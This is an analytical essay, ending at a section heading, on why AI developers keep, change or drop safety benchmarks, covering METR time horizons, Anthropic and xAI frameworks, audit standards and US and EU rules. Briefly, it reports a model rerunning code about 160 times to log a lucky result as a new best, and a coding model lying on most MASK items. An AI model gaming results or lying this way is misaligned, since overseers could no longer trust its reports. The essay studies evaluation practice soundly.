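METR limited the damage by running older models on the new tasks, but only 14 of the 33 with old estimates. Some models were no longer available, and others were too far from the frontier to be worth the effort. The very early ones, such as GPT-3, would have needed major changes to the scaffold. METR therefore kept their old results in its long-run trend, which still shows a doubling about every 196 days since 2019. Once a developer withdraws a model, outsiders can't run it on a new test, so its old scores may be the only record of what it could do.

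METR also changed the software that runs the tests, and here it used the same-task comparison, running five models on the old tasks under both systems. o3's horizon was 94 minutes under the old system (error range 49–171) and 78 under the new one (39–150). Those ranges overlap too much to show a difference, but when METR compared success rates task by task, it found that both o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better under the old system. A developer that changes its tasks and its software at once, without a check like this, can't tell how much of a change in scores comes from each.

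METR still considered the revision worthwhile. The revision raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the error range fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. The old suite gave a consistent series of results but had too few long tasks to measure the newest models well.

### The limits of the time horizon

A test that never changes may still have an uneven scale. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed results for 26 models on the revised suite and estimated how hard each task was for AI models. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take a person two minutes and tasks that take thirty, then rises steadily for longer ones. So going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026) argues more broadly, in *General capability*,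 that there is no scale for AI capability on which each step means the same amount of improvement, and that without one we can't say that AI is improving exponentially or that one model was a big leap. A fixed test doesn't solve this problem, but it does guarantee that a horizon of 30 minutes refers to the same tasks for every model, so comparisons over the same stretch of the scale still hold.

The revised suite also soon became too easy to measure the newest models reliably. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with an error range from 5.3 to 66 hours, and called the suite nearly saturated. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Longer tasks would bring another difficulty because METR's tasks are all self-contained,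 while most work that takes people months involves collaboration. METR (2026) pointed out that this makes it unclear what a horizon of several months would mean.

METR published a new round of results on 20 November 2026. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new plot includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker where success depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. On the earlier plot, the time horizon doubled every four months,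 which fits the doubling time of 131 days since 2023. Comparisons with that pace must allow for the change in tasks.

### Trends that bear on a threshold

A growth rate can have decision use as well as trend use. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is partly about the speed of AI progress, and to detect an acceleration the company needs a measure that also covers the period before it. When Epoch AI studied whether AI progress had sped up, it had only about a year of results on one machine-learning benchmark, WeirdML V2, from before reasoning models arrived, which limited its power to detect a change. A new test starts with no earlier results unless the developer can still run its old models.

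Anthropic has its own test for this threshold, called CoBench. The model being tested gets a snapshot of the company's code, logs, internal messages and documents from a past date and has to find the cause of a problem that Anthropic's engineers later solved. Another model grades its answer against the cause the engineers found. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score at least 85%.

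Anthropic ran CoBench on Claude Mythos 5.1 for the September 2026 system card. The model scored slightly below Opus 5 and somewhat above Mythos 5. Mythos 5 had scored somewhat below the April model, Mythos Preview, but in an earlier run that Anthropic describes as "not directly comparable". The CoBench scores therefore can't show whether Mythos 5.1 was better at this work than Mythos Preview, released about five months earlier. The September run also used a slightly larger set of problems than Anthropic's August risk report, so readers can't plot the two sets of results together.

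Enlarging the problem set did little harm to the threshold decision. Anthropic believed the extra problems had no large effect on scores, and it treated the result as further evidence that Mythos 5.1 could not replace its researchers. But a test of real internal work would be especially useful for spotting an acceleration, and the published results don't form a comparable series. If the old problems are still in the larger set, Anthropic could publish each model's score on those alone with little extra work.

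Anthropic recalculates every model's score on its combined capability index whenever it adds new benchmark results, holding Claude Sonnet 3.5 at 130 points. This is a form of linking, the statistical practice of placing scores from different tests on one scale. The new scores don't exactly match those in earlier reports, but Anthropic says the differences are well within its error ranges. In the September version, Mythos 5.1 scored about 162, roughly as far above the pre-Mythos Preview trend as other recent Mythos models. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had been a one-time jump and that the pace of progress had not increased further, which it could not have done using scores on unrelated scales.

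### Reasoning from an earlier model

If a developer has judged a model to be below a threshold, a weaker model should be below it too, so the developer only has to show that the new model is weaker. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also has a rule for models similar to ones already assessed.

Anthropic used this argument to clear Claude Sonnet 5, writing that its analysis of Mythos 5 "bounds the case for Sonnet 5" on automated AI research. Sonnet 5 did worse than Mythos 5 on every task that Anthropic reported. For example, it sped up the training of a language model 26-fold, compared with 70-fold for Mythos 5.

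Sonnet 5 can be over the threshold only if Mythos 5 is over it or Sonnet 5 is more capable than Mythos 5 at AI research. So the chance that Sonnet 5 is over the threshold is at most the chances of those two things added together. If Anthropic put them at 5% and 2% (invented figures), the chance for Sonnet 5 would be at most 7%. A stable test can lower the 2% by making the ranking more certain, but it doesn't change the 5%.

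The ranking has to come from the same test, and the new model should ideally be behind on every part of it. Sonnet 5 was behind Mythos 5 on all five tasks, but it beat Opus 4.7 on the compiler task and lost to it on the other four. Anthropic would have had a harder time arguing from a comparison with Opus 4.7, because it would have had to say how much the compiler task mattered.

Elicitation has to match as well, and the dangerous mistake is to elicit the new model less well than the old one. When Anthropic updated the Virology Capabilities Test to adjust how much newer models think before answering, Opus 5 went from leading Mythos 5 by 0.59 to 0.56 to trailing it by 0.55 to 0.59. These differences are small, and Anthropic doesn't consider them meaningful, but they show how easily a change in settings can reverse a close ranking.

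The test also needs to be hard enough that the models don't get every task right. If A and B both solve all 100 tasks, then b and c are both zero, and the formula for shared tasks gives a gap of zero with a standard error of zero. One model might still be far better at harder tasks, so a standard error of zero doesn't make it certain that they are equally capable.

Finally, the judgement about the first model has to be sound. In its August risk report, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated AI research as low, but with less confidence than before, partly because it saw early signs of possible acceleration. If the judgement about Mythos 5 is mistaken in a way that also applies to a weaker model, the judgement about Sonnet 5 is mistaken too.

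The argument gets weaker when a developer can say only that two models are comparable. Anthropic applied its conclusion about Opus 4.8 and novel biological weapons to Sonnet 5 because the two models were broadly comparable. But Sonnet 5 did better than Opus 4.8 on most versions of a test that involved predicting whether altered shells of a harmless virus will assemble. The risk from one such step is small, but the risk from a series of them could add up. If each of five successive models is three points better than the last, and the developer treats a three-point gap as comparable every time, the fifth will be 15 points ahead of the only model that went through a full assessment. The developer can avoid this by comparing each new model with the fully assessed one, which requires keeping the same test for as long as that model is the reference.

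## Why would a developer keep an old test?

When Anthropic explains why it still publishes scores from an outdated test, it usually mentions comparison with earlier models. Other reasons are mostly inferred from facts developers publish that would give them a motive, because they don't write that they kept a test to save money or avoid embarrassment. For xAI, which makes the Grok models, there are enough dated documents to check whether one of these motives had much effect.

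### What a new test costs

Anthropic's RNA task shows what a good human baseline involves. Dyno Therapeutics, a company that uses AI to engineer gene therapies, had given the task to 57 people since 2018, with a limit of two to three hours each. That is at most 171 hours of work, but Dyno took years to collect the results from suitably skilled people. Anthropic in one place calls them "candidates", which suggests that Dyno tested them while hiring. The RNA sequences also had to stay unpublished so that models could not have seen them in training. A replacement would need new unpublished data and a new group of people.

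Anthropic reports the hours allowed for its uplift trials but not their cost. Twelve biologists with PhD-level training each had 16 hours with Claude Mythos Preview to write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Ten more had up to 16 hours each to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. Together, the two groups had at most 352 hours, which would cost about $70,000 at an assumed rate of $200 an hour. The company also needed a control group, expert graders, more than a dozen specialists for red teaming, and a 96-point marking scheme with 18 errors that would each ruin the procedure. Even so, a developer of Anthropic's size would be unlikely to keep an old test to save that much.

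Time is probably the tighter limit. Red teaming and trials take so long that Anthropic ran them on an earlier version of Mythos Preview. It then used the automated tests to check that this version was about as capable as the released one. The quick tests therefore have a documented use that doesn't depend on any threshold, which is to justify applying slow results to a later version of the model. (A saturated test would be poor at this, since both versions would get top marks.)

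Baselines also take more hours of work as models improve, because the tasks have to be longer. One outside tester gave Mythos Preview a machine-learning problem based on unpublished research. Nobody had done the full task as a baseline, so the tester estimated from a simplified version that an experienced engineer would need between several days and a week to find and implement what the model found. Giving a 40-hour task to 57 people would take 2,280 hours of work, at least 13 times as many as Dyno's baseline. Anthropic also calls the supply of benchmarks at the frontier a bottleneck, because most of the benchmarks in its combined capability index are too easy for Mythos Preview.

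Developers differ in how much work they put into building new tests. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, compared the tests developers were using in late 2025. Anthropic had built its long virology tasks with SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science, and a set of private hacking exercises with the security company Irregular. For biology and chemistry, xAI relied on existing benchmarks, which cost very little to run again.

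The expense is documented, but its effect on whether developers keep old tests is inferred. Anthropic's example supports that inference only weakly, because the company replaced SecureBio's automated creative biology questions with expert red teaming, which is slower and surely more expensive.

### Promises that name a test

If a developer's safety framework sets a threshold on a named test, the developer has a reason to keep running that test, because otherwise nobody can tell whether it has kept its commitment. Bengio and colleagues listed xAI as one of two developers with thresholds of this kind, but xAI's current framework no longer has them.

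xAI's *RMF Draft* (February 2025) gave example thresholds of 15% on the Virology Capabilities Test and 65% on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biological knowledge. The same table showed that existing models had already exceeded both, with the best model scoring 35.4% on the Virology Capabilities Test and GPT-4 scoring 82.2% on WMDP-Bio. xAI said it would choose the real benchmarks and thresholds later.

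The first final framework, which xAI (2025) dated 20 August, had two limits on behaviour instead of thresholds of that kind. A model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry, and lie on fewer than half the questions in the MASK benchmark.

xAI made MASK a condition of release, although the test measures whether a model lies under pressure rather than whether it has dangerous capabilities. The tester asks the model a question neutrally and then asks it again in a situation that rewards a false answer. If the answers conflict, the model has lied. In one item, the model plays a marketing assistant at a zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths.

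Within a week, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9% on MASK, above the company's limit of 50%. xAI released the model anyway, explaining that it did not expect people to use a coding model widely as a general assistant, so the result did not raise serious concerns. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, objected that the limit contained no exception for how people would use a model. The post also argued that MASK had almost nothing to do with the risk of losing control of an AI system, and that 50% was far too lenient anyway.

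In December, xAI (2025) kept both limits and named the Virology Capabilities Test, WMDP, Cybench and a test of laboratory protocols, while reserving the right to revise the list. In April, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reported 27% dishonesty on "a modified version" of MASK. In June, xAI (2026) issued its current framework, which names no benchmark and gives no numerical limit. The company now writes that it uses "a set of benchmarks" and makes an overall judgement based on all the evidence.

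xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* later reported a dishonesty rate of 0.67%. The company had changed the grading so that obvious role-play no longer counts as lying, and it treated the score as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". The change is reasonable, because a model playing a zoo's marketing assistant may advertise mammoths while knowing that there are none. But the new score can't be compared with the old limit of 50%, which applied to the earlier grading.

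When a capability test saturates, every strong model crosses the threshold set on its score, so the developer must apply stronger safeguards to all of them or change the threshold. If a test of bad behaviour saturates at the good end, every model passes and the promise no longer constrains the developer. Both give the developer a reason to rewrite the framework. Some developers avoid the problem by not naming tests. Meta defines its thresholds by how much a model would help someone carry out a specific threat scenario. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) describes processes that can adopt better evaluations as they mature.

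There is some evidence that xAI kept using Cybench because its framework named it. On 7 April 2026, when the framework still listed the benchmark, xAI reported that Grok 4.20 had solved 53% of it. On the same day, Anthropic said that Cybench was no longer informative about the strongest models. After xAI removed the list of benchmarks from the framework in June, its cybersecurity tests for Grok 4.5 and 4.6 no longer included Cybench. But xAI also removed the Virology Capabilities Test and WMDP from the framework, and it still runs both. It also had a simpler reason to report Cybench in April, because Grok 4.20 was far from saturating it.

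### What a better test might reveal

A developer with stronger tests or better elicitation may find that an earlier "below threshold" decision was wrong. On Anthropic's kernel task, changing only the scaffold moved Claude Opus 4.6 from just short of the eight-hour mark to well past the forty-hour mark.

Keeping an old test lets a developer avoid the risk of discovering that it released a model without the right safeguards. The most careful way of replacing the test increases that risk. To connect a new test to the old record, the developer has to run earlier models on it, as METR did when it revised its time-horizon tasks, and one of those models may turn out to have been over a threshold. Testing only the newest model avoids the discovery, but then the new results can't be compared with the old ones.

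How much the discovery would hurt the developer depends on what it had already done. Anthropic's recent models already have the safeguards for known weapons, so a higher virology score for one of them would change little. Learning that a released model had met the threshold for novel weapons would be much worse, because Anthropic had judged its models to be below that threshold and relied on that judgement.

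Changing a test or threshold can also lead to accusations of moving the goalposts. Anthropic said it would probably reword its novel-weapons threshold to match its intentions, and later did. That was a sensible reason, but a company that had simply crossed its own threshold would give the same one. It helps that Anthropic explained the problem with the old wording before changing it.

The idea that developers keep old tests because they fear exposure is purely an inference. Anthropic's conduct is some evidence against it, since the company published its own higher kernel score and the problem with the threshold's wording. It also disclosed that it had found oversights late in its testing that put it at risk of underestimating the model. Still, if a developer decided not to run a better test, the public would have no record of it, so the cases outsiders can see are likely to be the more honest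 ones.

### Judgement in place of scores

When a test saturates, the developer may have only its staff's opinions to replace it with. Anthropic surveyed 18 employees about Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had a 50% chance of being able to do so after three months of work on its scaffold. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would have fallen if it had discussed the answers with the respondents, as happened with the previous model.

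If the 18 were a random sample, one in 18 would be compatible with anything from under 1% to about 27% of the staff holding that view. The larger problem is how to interpret a minority view. The respondents may have tried the model on different work, so the one who saw a replacement could be right about their own job. Follow-up conversations could help, but if the company talks only to people who gave high answers, the conversations can only lower the count.

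Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, criticised Anthropic's reliance on a staff survey when it released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. At the time, Anthropic treated the model as below the threshold if most of the staff surveyed thought it could not automate a junior researcher's job and most thought it made them less than three times as productive. Greenblatt argued that if even a quarter of them thought it could do the job, that would be strong evidence of a substantial chance that it could. He wanted Anthropic to publish the exact questions, survey people who had used the model for more than a week or two, and lower the bar for concern. He also wanted harder tasks that take a person a week or two.

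Greenblatt agreed that Opus 4.5 was very probably below the threshold. But he based this largely on evidence outside the system card, including METR's time horizons and an assumption that the model was not a big improvement on its predecessors. He would have been much less sure with the card alone.

METR reached a similar view of the survey that Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report, which covered models up to Opus 4.6. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the results gave little evidence about the overall risk because of the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions. It also cited METR's earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys, and judged that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion.

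Anthropic's published account of Mythos Preview answers some of this, whether or not the company meant it as a reply. Anthropic said it based its decision mainly on daily use of the model, which did not seem close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. It described this as a qualitative judgement by the Responsible Scaling Officer and admitted that it was "inherently difficult to make its basis legible", because the model does so well on any task defined clearly enough to be a formal test.

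Anthropic described several of the model's failures. In one, the model had finished speeding up a program and then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly rerunning the same code to get a lucky measurement. It recorded one lucky result as a new best. Examples like this are useful, but Anthropic chose them to illustrate the model's limitations, so they can't show how often it fails.

In a second staff survey, technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they were without AI. Anthropic calculated that this would less than double the overall pace of progress, because research also depends on computing power. It also calculated that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain about ten times as large. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked the company to explain its view even if the evidence was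 hard to convey or partly secret. The post also proposed that an outside party run such surveys, ideally in a standard form across companies.

Some of the evidence would stay private even then. Anthropic says its most direct reason for thinking that AI did not cause the jump to Mythos Preview is that the people who made the advances did so without much help from AI. This is also the evidence it can support least in public, because the research is sensitive, though it gave outside reviewers more detail.

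An old test is easier to understand and check. Anyone can see that 399× is more than 190×, and outsiders can rerun a public benchmark such as Cybench on models they have access to. It would be natural for a developer to keep publishing such scores because its real reasons are hard to show. Anthropic has documented this difficulty but has not given it as a reason for keeping a test.

### When it pays to drop a test

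A developer can also gain by dropping a test when its models exceed the threshold, since that result may oblige it to add safeguards or delay a release. xAI dropped thresholds between its draft framework and the August 2025 version, which fits this motive. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* notes that Grok 4's cybersecurity results were well above the draft's examples. It also suggests a more innocent explanation, that xAI may have thought the tests could no longer show that a model was safe. In biology and chemistry, the company was relying on safeguards anyway, so it had less need for a capability threshold.

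The motive explains xAI's removal of the MASK limit less well. A coding model had exceeded the limit in August 2025, but the latest general model was comfortably within it by the time xAI removed it.

A developer can also keep the test but drop its threshold. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, published in August 2026 under the company's newer name, reports 67.4% on the Virology Capabilities Test, about three times the average of expert virologists. It also reports 90.0% on WMDP-Bio, where the scores of the company's models have barely changed since Grok 4.20. SpaceXAI concludes that Grok 4.6 is below the "safety thresholds" in its June framework, but the framework doesn't give them. The draft's example thresholds of 15% and 65% are an uncertain guide, because xAI may have meant them for models with safeguards switched on.

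A developer has less incentive to drop a test when the result no longer has negative consequences for the company. Anthropic's older biology tests concerned safeguards it already applied, so it gained little by leaving them out. It had more to gain by dropping the AI research suite, which it had once used to help argue that its models were below a threshold, but it had played those tests down long before it stopped running them. In its June 2026 framework, xAI gave no specific reason for removing its numerical limits, and said only that its approach might change as it gained experience.

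## Why would an auditor or regulator prefer the accepted test?

An audit is an outside party's check of a developer's conduct or claims against stated criteria. It is easiest when the developer has promised something definite, and a promise to run a familiar test and publish the score is among the most definite in AI safety.

Mandatory audits of this kind have barely begun. Illinois is the first American state to require them, starting in 2028. Any claim about what auditors will prefer is therefore mostly a prediction, based on how auditors work in other fields and on the wording of the rules that AI auditors and regulators will apply.

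### How an audit works

Accountants have general rules for checking things other than financial accounts, such as a company's internal controls or its contribution to sustainable development. The main international rules are in *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). They cover almost any subject that an auditor can measure against criteria, though the board did not write them with AI in mind.

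An auditor working to this standard needs criteria, evidence and a conclusion. The IAASB defines criteria as the "benchmarks used to measure or evaluate" something. Here "benchmarks" has its ordinary meaning, not the AI sense of a standardised set of questions. The evidence is the information the auditor uses to reach the conclusion, and the auditor has to consider both its quantity and quality. The auditor states the conclusion in a written report, which should give the people who rely on it more confidence in what the company has said.

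Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to give the model 40 hacking exercises before each release, with ten attempts at each, and to add safeguards if the model solves more than 15. The developer then reports in the system card that the model solved 12. An auditor would use the promises as criteria. The evidence would include the logs of all 400 attempts, the program that graded them, the dates of the runs and interviews with staff. The auditor would then give an opinion on whether the developer kept its promises and reported the result correctly.

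Audits can provide different levels of assurance. For what the IAASB calls reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to state an opinion outright. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and reports only whether they found anything suggesting that the company's statement is wrong. Readers told only that a developer was audited won't know which level the auditor provided.

### Checking the promise and checking the test

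The auditor in this example can be very sure of some things. Suppose the grading program marked 20 of the 400 attempts wrongly. An auditor who reads 60 attempts chosen at random has about a 96% chance of seeing at least one of the errors. The auditor can then read the rest and work out whether the true score is above 15.

An auditor can't tell from the logs whether the exercises measure danger. To judge that, the auditor would have to ask whether any model able to carry out a serious attack would necessarily be able to solve more than 15 of them, whether the prompts and tools brought out the model's best performance, and whether the developer is still worried about the right attackers. Those questions need security specialists, who may disagree with each other. If the exercises are the wrong ones, the auditor can honestly report full compliance for a developer that has just released a dangerous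 model.

xAI's record shows how far apart the two checks can be. Anyone could see that its coding model had broken the August 2025 limit on dishonesty by comparing two numbers, although the benchmark had little to do with dangerous capabilities. The overall judgement that replaced the limit in June 2026 may well be a better way to decide, but an auditor would find it much harder to say whether xAI had followed its framework.

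### What makes a yardstick suitable

An auditor can't accept just any criteria. Under ISAE 3000, the auditor has to establish before taking the job that they are suitable, and the IAASB lists five characteristics to look for. Applied to two kinds of evidence that developers now use, they come out roughly like this:

| Characteristic | What suitable criteria do | Old public test with a fixed score | Staff judgement of a model |
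|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Produce information that helps readers make decisions | Poor once every strong model passes | Good, if the staff know the model well |
| Completeness | Leave out nothing that could reasonably affect those decisions | Poor, since it covers one step towards harm | Better, since staff can consider anything they noticed |
| Reliability | Let different auditors reach reasonably consistent results | Good | Poor |
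| Neutrality | Produce information free from bias | Fairly good, unless the questions have leaked | Doubtful, since the staff work for the developer |
| Understandability | Produce information that readers can understand | Good | Mixed |

An old test does badly on relevance and completeness, which matter most to someone deciding whether a model is safe to release. It does well on reliability, which an auditor needs to reach a conclusion that a second auditor would confirm. The IAASB leaves the weighting of these criteria to professional judgement, so a cautious auditor can favour reliability.

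The evidence that has replaced saturated tests is hard to audit under the standard. The IAASB rules out "vague descriptions of expectations or judgments of an individual's experiences" as criteria. Anthropic cleared Claude Mythos Preview on automated AI research mainly on the basis of its staff's experience with the model. An auditor could accept the staff's impressions as evidence, but would still need a criterion to judge them against, and "could this model replace our researchers?" is a loose criterion.

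Auditors also have to do more work before using some criteria than others. If a law prescribes the criteria, or a recognised body of experts issues them through a transparent process, ISAE 3000 lets the auditor presume they are suitable unless there are signs otherwise. The auditor can't presume this when a company designs its own criteria for the occasion, and has to make sure that they won't mislead readers. It helps if the readers have acknowledged that the criteria suit their purposes. An auditor would have to do this extra work before using a developer's new private test.

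A test doesn't get the presumption just because it is familiar, though. The IAASB lists publication in a scholarly journal as just another way criteria can arise. Even an officially approved test would lose the presumption if there were clear signs against it. An auditor could not reasonably ignore a sign like Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that Cybench was "no longer sufficiently informative" about the strongest models.

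### What an auditor has to redo

If the test hasn't changed since last year, the auditor starts with last year's file. The auditor already knows how the grader works and what errors it makes, and has found a specialist who understands the subject. Regulators and the public can also see the new score next to the old one.

If the developer replaces a question set on viruses with a laboratory trial involving 20 people, the auditor must decide again under ISAE 3000 whether the criteria are suitable. For reasonable assurance, the auditor must also understand the developer's controls over how it produces the new results. The auditor will probably need help from an outside biologist, and must assess that person's competence and objectivity, agree on the scope of the work and judge whether the work was good enough. Last year's checks of the old grader no longer help. It is also impossible to say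 whether the model has improved unless the developer can link the two tests.

The auditor's job gets harder if the developer runs both tests and they disagree. For example, the old test might put the model well below the capability threshold and the new one might put it above. When two sources of evidence conflict, the IAASB requires the auditor to work out what further checks would resolve the conflict, and these could be slow and expensive. If the developer runs only the old test, the auditor avoids this extra work.

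An auditor may also realise during the engagement that the criteria are unsuitable. The standard then requires the auditor to consider withdrawing, where the law allows it. An auditor who stays has to issue a qualified or adverse conclusion, or decline to give one. No client wants any of these outcomes. Auditors who accepted the same test in previous years have another reason to avoid rejecting it, since readers will then doubt the earlier reports.

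These pressures are inferred from the rules and from ordinary self-interest, and other pressures work against them. An auditor has to consider suitability again in each engagement, with what the IAASB calls professional scepticism. Signing off on a test that the developer itself has called saturated would look very bad after an accident. The balance depends largely on whether readers of audit reports notice outdated tests. If they don't, an auditor who uses an old test benefits from the savings and takes very little of the blame.

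A regulator would have a similar choice. If it orders a company to delay a release because a model scored above a published threshold, it can show a court the threshold and the score. If it bases the order on the opinions of five experts, the company could hire five others to dispute them.

### What American law does to old tests

American legislators have shown some preference for measures that outsiders can check. *California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) includes a finding that the state needs "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting by frontier developers". The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Officials who recommend updates to its definitions must consider whether people other than the developer can verify who is covered. These provisions determine which companies the law applies to, not how dangerous a model is, but a legislature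 that wants standardised, objective reports will probably find a table of scores easier to accept than an account of staff impressions.

SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company approaches "defining and assessing thresholds" for dangerous capabilities, but the company chooses the thresholds and the tests. The company must review the framework every year, and if it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and "a justification for that modification".

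New York's rules are nearly the same as California's. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, a large developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" thresholds, while California requires a description of how it "approaches" them. New York's requirement is slightly stronger, but no test appears by name in either law. A state office can make rules to implement the Act and may consider additional reporting requirements, so a more specific requirement could come later.

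Under both laws, a test becomes binding when the developer writes it into its framework. The developer must then either run the test or amend the framework and explain why. Replacing an outdated test therefore takes one amended document and a few paragraphs of reasons, which is too little work to keep a bad test in use by itself. The amendment also makes the change visible.

The penalties may have a larger effect. In New York a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. It is easier to prove that a developer broke a precise promise, so its lawyers have reason to prefer a framework that names no tests. xAI removed its list of benchmarks and its numerical limits about five months after SB 53 came into force. The timing is consistent with this motive, but xAI did not cite the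 law and had other possible motives.

The laws require developers to justify material changes to their frameworks, but much of what determines a score's meaning is in the system card. Anthropic, for example, redefined high concern on its DNA screening test in a system card. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". That could include scoring rules like these, in which case material changes to them need a published justification. If it covers only the document the company calls its framework, a developer can redefine what counts as alarming without publishing a justification.

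The laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. A developer might break this rule by offering a low score as reassurance while knowing that its elicitation was weak. Labels such as Anthropic's "not used for the RSP determination" are therefore good practice and also help protect the developer.

For companies that already have a framework, the easiest way to comply is to use it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a law firm's advice to AI developers, recommends checking whether existing governance and documentation practices can meet the new obligations. This is sensible advice, but following it could lead a company to include a list of tests from 2025 in a 2027 filing.

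### The first required audits

Illinois went further with SB 315, which its governor signed on 7 July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent third-party auditor every year from 1 January 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes this requirement as having "no analog in California or New York law".

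The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor must have access to all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The audit report must cover the auditor's methods, the developer's internal controls and any material deviations from the rules. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

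The audit covers "compliance with the requirements of this Section", which include publishing a framework and complying with it. In the hacking example, the auditor has to check whether the developer ran the 40 exercises as promised, but nobody has to check whether they were the right exercises. Because the criteria come from a statute, an auditor following ISAE 3000 could presume that those criteria are suitable and go straight to the logs. An outdated test could go through this audit every year without anyone examining whether the test is still adequate.

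The same section requires the developer to review its framework annually and update it "as appropriate", and includes the ban on misleading statements about risk. An auditor could reasonably ask what the annual review concluded about a test on which every recent model has scored 100%, but could also note only that the review took place.

Illinois also requires developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments in a machine-readable format, to make their claims easier to verify. Scores fit this format more easily than an account of what expert red teamers thought, and they are most useful when they come from the same test each time.

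### Europe's demand for the state of the art

In Europe the pressure to replace old tests is more direct. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission says the code's safety and security chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting of that chapter call the code a voluntary tool in a statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

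Companies that sign recognise that they will often have to adopt "at least the state of the art" in assessing and reducing risk, except where a less advanced method can conclusively rule out a risk. So a company can presumably keep using an old rule-out test on a model weak enough to fail it.

The demand covers how a developer runs a test as well as which test it chooses. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares developers' practice with an appendix to the code that calls for at least state-of-the-art elicitation, matched to the abilities of the people who might misuse the model, through measures such as adapting the computing budget, tools and prompts. At least one developer in the comparison reported whether any of five attempts at a task succeeded. A model that succeeds on 20% of single attempts will succeed at least once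 in five independent attempts 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). A developer that kept the same questions but moved from one attempt to five would satisfy the code better, but its new scores would not be comparable with its earlier ones.

The code also separates two questions that an audit can treat as one. At least once every 12 months after releasing a model, a company must assess whether it did what its framework says ("adherence") and whether the processes in the framework suit the risks from its models, both now and over the next 12 months ("adequacy"). A company that still relied on a saturated test could pass on adherence and fail on adequacy. But the company makes this assessment itself, so it is a weaker check than an outsider's assessment would be. When the company changes the framework, it must include a changelog that explains how and why.

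Other parts of the code make old scores worth keeping. A company needn't repeat parts of earlier assessments that are "still appropriate". It also runs lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at set points during a model's life, and the results can lead to a full assessment. A quick test that the company has run many times works well here, because a sudden jump in the score is easy to see. The company must also estimate in its framework when its models will exceed the highest level of risk they have reached so far, which is hard without a consistent series of results.

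Comparable scores help a company most when they help show that a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed, because the code treats such models more lightly. The company needn't publish summaries of its framework and model reports for them, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. It can also skip the independent outside evaluators that the code otherwise requires, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The comparison is based on benchmark results and on features such as the model's architecture. Companies can usually make it only with their own models, because they lack the necessary information about others.

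This is the argument from an earlier model in legal form, and it gives a company a reason to keep its reference model's scores and rerun the same tests. The company could instead run both models on a new benchmark, and the general requirement to use state-of-the-art methods presumably applies to the benchmarks in the comparison too. But reusing existing scores is easier, and if the test has saturated, two models will look similarly safe even when one is far more capable. To notice this, the regulator would need to examine the test itself as well as the matching scores.

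Developers will probably see this route as a normal part of a framework. METR (2025) published a template, based mainly on the code, with sections on similarly safe or safer models and on estimated timelines to higher levels of risk.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois Act | European code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Audits start in 2028 | Published July 2025, voluntary |
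| Names a test in its rules on frameworks | No | No | No | No |
| If the framework changes | Publish a justification of material changes within 30 days | Same | Same | Record how and why in a changelog |
| Required outside check | None | None | Yearly audit of compliance | Outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| Main effect on old tests | Makes changes to named tests visible | Same, and fines may discourage naming tests | Auditors may check only that the test was run | Pushes tests to change, but rewards comparable scores |

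### How outsiders checked developers in 2026

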